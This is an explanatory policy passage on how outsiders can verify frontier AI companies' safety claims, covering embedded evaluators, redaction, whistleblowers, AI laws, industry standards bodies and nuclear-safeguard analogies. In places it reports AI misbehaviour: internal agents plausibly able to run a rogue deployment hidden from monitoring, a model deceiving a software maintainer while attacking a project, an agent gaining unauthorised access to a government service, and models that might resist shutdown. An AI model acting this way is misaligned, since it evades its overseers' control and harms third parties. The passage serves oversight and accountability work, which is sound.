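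Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Frontier AI companies can afford these fees, so the shortage of qualified auditors and the companies' reluctance to open their files are probably bigger obstacles.

### METR's pilot at four companies

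METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was an early attempt to assess companies instead of individual products. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public information that could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor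 edits in response to their comments.

METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against a company's security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. "Plausibly" is METR's judgement of mixed evidence, not a measured probability. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so a customer or regulator cannot learn from the summary which had the weakest controls.

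METR disclosed the concessions it made to get this access. Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved information for the report, so the public might never have known if a fifth company had taken part and left. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That is a normal editorial standard, but METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced some of its judgements.

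The pilot had some of the access of an AAL-2 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale, such as access to internal models and unpublished information about monitoring. But the assessment window was only a month, and much of the evidence came from the companies, so the pilot probably deserves little more trust than an AAL-1 audit on anything a company had reason to hide.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

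In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

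Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed a letter setting out what such arrangements would need to be credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company and control what they write.
- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disagree with it and with one another in public.
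- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, and can speak directly to the board. The company may ask only for time-limited redactions, for a few reasons such as security and customers' privacy.
- The company cannot punish evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff.

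Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

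OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in mid-November. The terms for two, Apollo Research and the non-profit laboratory Transluce, are detailed enough to compare with Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe these terms, as do statements quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

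| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant data, monitoring records, conversations with researchers | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; transcripts and safety documents |
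| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information; METR may reveal that it did so and whether its findings depended on the missing material | OpenAI may request removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; Transluce may reveal whether this meaningfully affected its conclusions |

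The other two evaluators at OpenAI have narrower tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internal computations during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

### How the terms compare with the letter

The two companies differ most in the access they give auditors. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what the letter's signatories asked for. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

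Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's terms do not meet Altman's pledge, and notes that former OpenAI safety researchers consider them unacceptable. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a separate commitment, the White House accord on superintelligence, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a retreat, but still welcomes the pilots because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

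The limits matter more for some of the claims Apollo will assess, such as the claim that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. If Apollo finds no attempts, the value of that result will depend on which records it was allowed to search. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo has warned that OpenAI's restrictions could leave it unable to determine whether models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

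Both companies use several evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. But the evaluators mostly cover different subjects, so readers will rarely be able to compare two independent answers to the same question.

None of the three arrangements in the table fully meets the condition on publication, because the companies can remove more kinds of confidential material than the letter allows. Transluce has the tightest restriction. It will test at least one model that the public cannot use and say nothing publicly about the results. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can raise concerns with that committee directly. The public may therefore not learn of a serious problem that Transluce reports to the directors.

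Protection against retaliation seems weakest. The terms Transluce lists include a way to appeal against OpenAI's decisions, but no guarantee of future access if its report is unflattering. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which Transluce could lose if OpenAI withdrew access.

### What redaction does to a finding

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents evaluators as a way around this problem, since they can examine the withheld information and publish reasoned conclusions. Leaks are a realistic concern. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes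 the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much the public can miss when evaluators must keep information confidential. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

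Some of that evidence is public. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check METR's judgement where it mattered most. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable assessment.

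Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that evaluators should do more than this. Outsiders might have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should see enough of the evidence to judge for themselves what it means. Publication also lets other companies copy good safety methods, and makes it easier to recognise an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly with the company. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has made the related point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

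Cotra, who works at METR but was not writing on its behalf, also doubts that evaluators should focus on verification yet. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, so Cotra would have outside investigators look for new evidence, as scientists do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that the developer make safety claims first and evaluators then try to verify or falsify them. Cotra's objection is weaker if the developer and evaluators first agree on a precise claim. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI starts from specific claims, but an investigator who checks only those could miss a danger that nobody thought to write down.

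### Staff interviews and whistleblowers

A document may show that a safety review took place but not that the reviewers had only two days to do it, which auditors could learn by asking them. Interviews are therefore one of the few ways to learn whether a company follows its written procedures in spirit, and whether staff feel able to object. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditors interview people from the safety, security, policy and product teams and compare their answers with the records.

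Interviewing employees works only if the auditors know whom to ask and the employees can answer candidly. An employee may say little if a manager is in the room or will read the notes, which is why the letter's signatories want private, one-to-one conversations. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one person's mistake, but it also keeps an employee's account out of the public report when OpenAI disputes it and there is no other proof.

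A whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing unprompted, can reveal that a record exists so that an auditor knows to request it. Large secret projects are especially vulnerable to whistleblowing because many people have to know about them. If 200 people know about a hidden training run, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 20 people, it is only 18%. However, employees do not decide independently, since the same loyalty or fear of dismissal may keep all of them quiet. The number who need to know could also shrink as AI agents do more of the work.

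Whistleblowers can also be wrong. An engineer may see chips running at night without knowing that another team declared the work. A verifier should treat a report as a lead and check it against logs or other witnesses. Brundage and colleagues include rewards at AAL-4 for whistleblowers who disclose theft or unaccounted computing. Rewards would probably bring in more reports, both true and false, so auditors would need time to investigate them.

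Insiders' willingness to speak depends partly on what they could lose. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Traditional whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, so they offer little protection to someone who reports a dangerous but legal decision.

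California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to journalists or embedded evaluators. It also leaves out many employees who might notice a problem, such as an engineer who maintains the data centre. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

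### Payment and other threats to independence

Companies in many industries pay the firms that audit them. This gives auditors who hope to be rehired a reason to be lenient, and companies a reason to look for lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues would accept company payment at the lower levels of assurance if auditors disclosed their financial relationships. From AAL-2, they want auditors to have other sources of income and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They also propose a body to inspect auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

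METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. These are small benefits compared with a fee. The larger risk is that evaluators who refuse money still need access, because they have little to report without it.

Other relationships raise clearer questions about independence. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Accenture, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture is now one of Anthropic's evaluators, which appears to conflict with the letter's first condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Mowshowitz regards Goodfire's role at OpenAI as closer to contract work than independent assessment,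 and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence. OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part. This lets it screen for security risks and conflicts of interest, but a company could use the same power to keep out a critic.

Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges believes that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also argues that METR has too few staff for the job.

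METR's record partly addresses this criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was too small. METR's later disagreement over the early-warning threshold was also unwelcome to Anthropic. METR is evidently willing to criticise the company in public, but outsiders cannot tell what it chose to leave out.

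The reviews also had limits unrelated to friendship. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. In an earlier review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk, METR had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable against a developer trying to game the review. METR had also stated in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

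METR's access has grown a great deal since then, but Gyges's remaining objection, about authority, still applies. Bank supervisors get their powers from law, so a bank cannot send them away when it dislikes their findings. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, which the company can withdraw.

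## What do current laws let regulators check?

As of late 2026, most AI laws require developers to describe how they manage severe risks. These laws penalise false statements, but they leave testing to the developers and give outside verifiers no right of access that a company cannot withdraw. The main exception is the European Union, whose regulator can demand access to a model and test it.

| Law | What the developer must state | What the regulator may demand | Who tests | Largest fine |
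|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | How it tested the model, what systemic risks it found and how it reduced them; serious incidents | Documents, then access to the model, including source code | The developer; the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework; a report on each new model; risks from internal use; critical incidents | Only the required reports, unless the attorney general investigates | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | $1 million per violation |
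| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The required reports | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The results of its risk assessment and risk reduction | Documents and entry to offices, if the ministry suspects a violation | The developer | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

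For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier example could perform that many in about a month. The developer of such a model has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

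These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. In 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the parts of the Act that cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not propose changing the timetable for its enforcement powers over these duties.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, normally starts by asking for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complied, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can also send the Office a formal alert about a model. The Commission may request access through the model's API or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses. The EU AI Act mentions source code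 but not weights, so a developer might dispute a request to run probes on a model's activations.

Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for evaluators and find none. It also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

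The developer still chooses the outside evaluators, but it knows that the AI Office might repeat their work. The strength of this threat depends on the Office's staff and tools, because a legal right to examine a model does not make its hidden aims easier to find.

### SB 53 and the bill it replaced

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must arise from specific causes, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

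A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, and then follow it. The developer sets its own thresholds, so it could choose lax ones, meet them and still comply. Before releasing a new model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though it may report that none were.

Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally. The summary is useful because no outsider can test a model that only the company's staff can use. But the office has no right to inspect the model or read the assessment behind the summary. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

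The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. To win a case, the attorney general would need evidence of what the developer knew, which might come from a whistleblower or a court order for internal records.

Incident reporting rules also leave gaps. A developer normally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which mostly means one involving injury, death or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project in July, it deceived the project's maintainer rather than Anthropic, and nobody was hurt. An incident like that would probably not have to be reported.

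SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and let the attorney general read their unredacted safety plans. If a violation caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations.

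After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a different approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify", and SB 53 was written to put them into law. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the new bill as much narrower than SB 1047.

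Seth and Sankarapu say that SB 53 kept SB 1047's claims about catastrophic risk but removed the means of verifying them. That is fair about the audits, but they also list civil penalties among the things lawmakers dropped. SB 53 does have civil penalties, though they are much smaller than SB 1047's could have been.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and publish annual reports. Those assessments could become an effective check if the office hires people who can tell a weak safety framework from a strong one. Illinois has also adopted a framework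 inspired by SB 53.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties apply to the most advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers have to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to respond to incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a violation, its officials can demand documents, enter a company's offices and order it to correct the problem.

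On paper, South Korean officials can enter a developer's premises more easily than Californian officials can, but a large company could treat the maximum fine as a minor expense. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company that wants to keep doing business in South Korea, an order to correct a violation matters more than the fine.

Australia may go further on testing. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes government plans for a new AI regulator, compulsory incident reports and third-party evaluation of models. The government announced the plans in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics service in June.

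### The Carnegie study of "trust but verify"

A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied how California should put the law into practice. In the report's account, lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but those who wait may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check what they say.

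The report identifies several decisions that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a safety framework and which incident reports to examine first. These decisions affect what anyone can check. A vague claim such as "We test for dangerous biological abilities" is almost impossible to refute. But if a framework names the tests, the passing score and the deadline for running them, a whistleblower or auditor can show that the company did something else.

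Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first recommendation is probably the most urgent, because under SB 53 California receives statements from developers but has no general power to test whether they are true.

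The report's writers know the law well, but some have close ties to it. Singer and two others also worked on the California report behind SB 53. One writer has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives the incident reports. These ties don't make their recommendations wrong, but the writers were unlikely to conclude that the whole approach was a mistake.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 would give officials no emergency power to respond if they learned from a developer's disclosures that a catastrophe was about to happen. Better reporting would not supply that power.

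### Measuring the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI laws increasingly presume evidence that outsiders do not have enough access to produce. To measure the problem, they use a five-step scale based on Casper and colleagues' access levels, with black-box access at the bottom and a state presence inside the developer at the top. For each law or guideline i, they estimate two positions on this scale:

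- Aᵢ is the access that someone would need to produce the evidence the law accepts.
- Vᵢ is the access that independent verifiers can routinely get.

The audit gap is the interval from Vᵢ to Aᵢ. A law is green if Vᵢ is at least as high as Aᵢ, which means there is no gap. It is amber if verifiers could close the gap with a better access arrangement, such as a secure facility where they can study a model without copying it. It is red if closing the gap would take access that verifiers do not yet have on any scale.

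Vᵢ is based on what four evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, could normally see under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Aᵢ is based on what each law requires developers to document, what would have to be true of the model for that document to be meaningful, what evidence the law accepts, and how much access that evidence implies.

They coded 21 instruments in this way. Seventeen are laws, guidelines or other official instruments from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, which include SB 1047 and companies' own safety frameworks, are there for comparison. They coded SB 53, SB 1047 and the EU's rules for high-risk AI red. They coded sixteen amber, including South Korea's law and the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. They gave a UN resolution no colour.

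Singapore's voluntary AI Verify scheme was the only one rated partly green. It tests properties such as bias and robustness against fixed measures, and anyone with ordinary access to the system can repeat those tests. It does not try to establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu distinguish between satisfying a statute and verifying a claim. A developer that tests whether its model would resist being shut down, finds no sign of this and publishes a summary has done what SB 53 requires. An outsider who reads the summary still can't tell whether the model would resist, or even whether the developer ran the tests well. The EU's rules for high-risk systems create a similar problem. They require that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, but a diagram of which words most influenced an answer might satisfy an inspector without showing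 how the model reached it.

### How far the measure holds up

The colours depend heavily on judgement, as the red rating for SB 53 shows. Seth and Sankarapu code the law as accepting evidence from behavioural tests and documents, the same as South Korea's law and the EU's rules for systemic risk, both of which they rate amber. They rate SB 53 red because they read it as presuming that a developer can show that its model has no hidden objectives. But the statute requires the developer to assess the risk and report the results, not to show that there are no hidden objectives. It would be acceptable for a developer to report that it looked, found nothing and might have missed something.

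They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. SB 53 was one of the four, but they got its penalties wrong. Their estimate of outsiders' access predates METR's arrangement at Anthropic, although one company's invitation doesn't make such access routine.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings are partly a matter of judgement. They changed the five most debatable ones and found that their main conclusion held, because verifiers still could not confirm the most serious claims. That conclusion is probably right, but it depends little on the ratings. Nobody can yet show that a model has no hidden aims, even with access to its weights, so it would be a mistake for any law to treat a developer's assurance of this as proof. The 21 ratings are more useful for finding where laws might make this mistake than for measuring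 how common it is.

A duty to disclose can be useful even if nobody can verify the main claim. In May, METR pointed out that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not support its own conclusion. METR needed no new legal power to do this, only a written argument to criticise. Published frameworks also let outsiders see when a company weakens a commitment, and let employees compare the company's commitments with what they see at work. Some disclosures are easy to check. For example, if a developer reports that an outside evaluator had access to a model for ten days, the evaluator can say whether that is true.

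Seth and Sankarapu would reply that weak evidence tends to become the standard. Companies want to release products quickly, governments want their own industries to lead, and behavioural tests are easier than studying a model's internals. Once one law accepts the easier evidence, lawmakers are likely to copy it in the next. They present this as a reasonable expectation rather than a proven trend, though the spread of SB 53's approach to New York and Illinois is consistent with it. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring each safety report to state what its evidence cannot show.

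### Government testing without a statute

No US law entitles the federal government to access the frontier models it tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, does some of this testing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers give evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

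The testing framework that the White House completed in August under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that the framework protects the intellectual property of companies that submit a model and sets requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider threats. These terms make it safer for a company to share a model, but they may also keep the public from learning much about the results.

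A company that depends on government contracts or goodwill may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test. The administration has already persuaded OpenAI to restrict a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Unlike that approach, a statute would normally set out who decides, on what grounds, and how a company could appeal.

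That licensing system is in the MONITOR Act, one of three bills before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external use. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

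None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the AGORA database's entry for the *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal that would replace state AI laws with a national standard and create no new regulator. If Congress passed a law like this, California and New York might lose their reporting rules before anyone had learned much from them.

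Any of these schemes would need more expert staff. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. IFP also wants CAISI to help lead a consortium that would build test sites for chip verification and eventually a fully verifiable data centre.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies promised technical safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord is "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce the promises, though it leaves room for later legislation.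 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

The accord originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to some in early December. By the end of 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance.

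Regulators will be able to verify easily from the contract that a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the audit is any good. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that reads a few policies and interviews a few managers, which would be at best a limited audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The deadlines would be more useful if auditors were also guaranteed a minimum level of access and the findings had to be published.

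### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It had apparently not launched by early December.

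The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that it would also define how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the necessary testing, but it was unclear how the two bodies would divide the work.

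In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an oversight body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Those firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. Under the proposal, companies would submit AI models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous biological, cyber and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States.

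There is a reasonable case for letting the industry set the first standards, because the companies employ most of the people who know how to test these models and can update a standard much faster than Congress can amend a law. A shared standard would also make it harder for one company to gain an advantage by testing less than its rivals. If every developer reported incidents in the same format, outsiders could compare incidents across companies for the first time. Certified auditors would also be useful, particularly because six companies are due to hire an auditor by 31 December.

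The main argument against it is that companies would write the rules for judging their own products. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to issuers paying credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by having more public than industry representatives on its board, though critics worry that the public members can also develop conflicts of interest. The article recommends that AI companies not fund decisions about what counts as "safe" or "tested", though they could pay for shared testing equipment.

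An AI standards body would face difficulties that FINRA does not. Its test results could be national security secrets, and its early access to every leading model would make it a target for spies. European and Asian governments may also be reluctant to accept standards from a body that American companies fund.

Smaller developers have a different worry. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of assessments, but might have to meet the authority's standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that a few leading companies could use the standards to keep out competitors, especially those that publish their models' weights. This concern and the worry about lax rules can both be justified, because companies that write a standard can make it easy for themselves to meet even if it is expensive for everyone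 else.

The planned AI standards authority is least like FINRA in enforcement. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of its rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI companies first wanted federal oversight as well, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. The plan gives the authority no stated enforcement powers, so a company that disliked its findings might be able to leave.

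## What could an international oversight body verify?

The planned standards authority would have no legal power in China, and no country's law lets its officials inspect a rival's data centres. Proposals to close that gap usually start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. As of December 2026, AI has no equivalent. If governments created one and gave it access, it could soon count the chips in known data centres, and after several years of engineering it might be able to check what those chips were doing. It could not rule out that a dangerous model existed somewhere.

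### How nuclear safeguards work

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to declare its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Each plant then sends the IAEA itemised inventories. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, these give the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material, and any changes since the last report. Inspectors use them to calculate how much is unaccounted for:

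missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should finish with 520 kg. If inspectors measure 514 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for, slightly less than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. The cause could be theft or measurement error. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, an error of 1% would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

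Seals and cameras spare nuclear inspectors from measuring everything again. An intact seal on a container shows that nobody has opened it since the last visit, and a camera records what moved in the meantime. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton swabs, which pick up microscopic particles that can reveal how highly a plant has enriched uranium, even after the operator has cleaned the plant.

None of this reveals a plant that the country has kept secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a weapons programme alongside declared sites that had passed inspection. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives the IAEA more information and lets it visit more places at short notice. The agency also studies satellite images, trade records and intelligence from member states.

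Krawec credits the system's reliability to analysts comparing a state's reports with what inspectors collect and with information from other sources. In 1992, for example, samples from North Korea did not match its account of how much plutonium it had produced. The IAEA had detected a false declaration but could not make North Korea correct it, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

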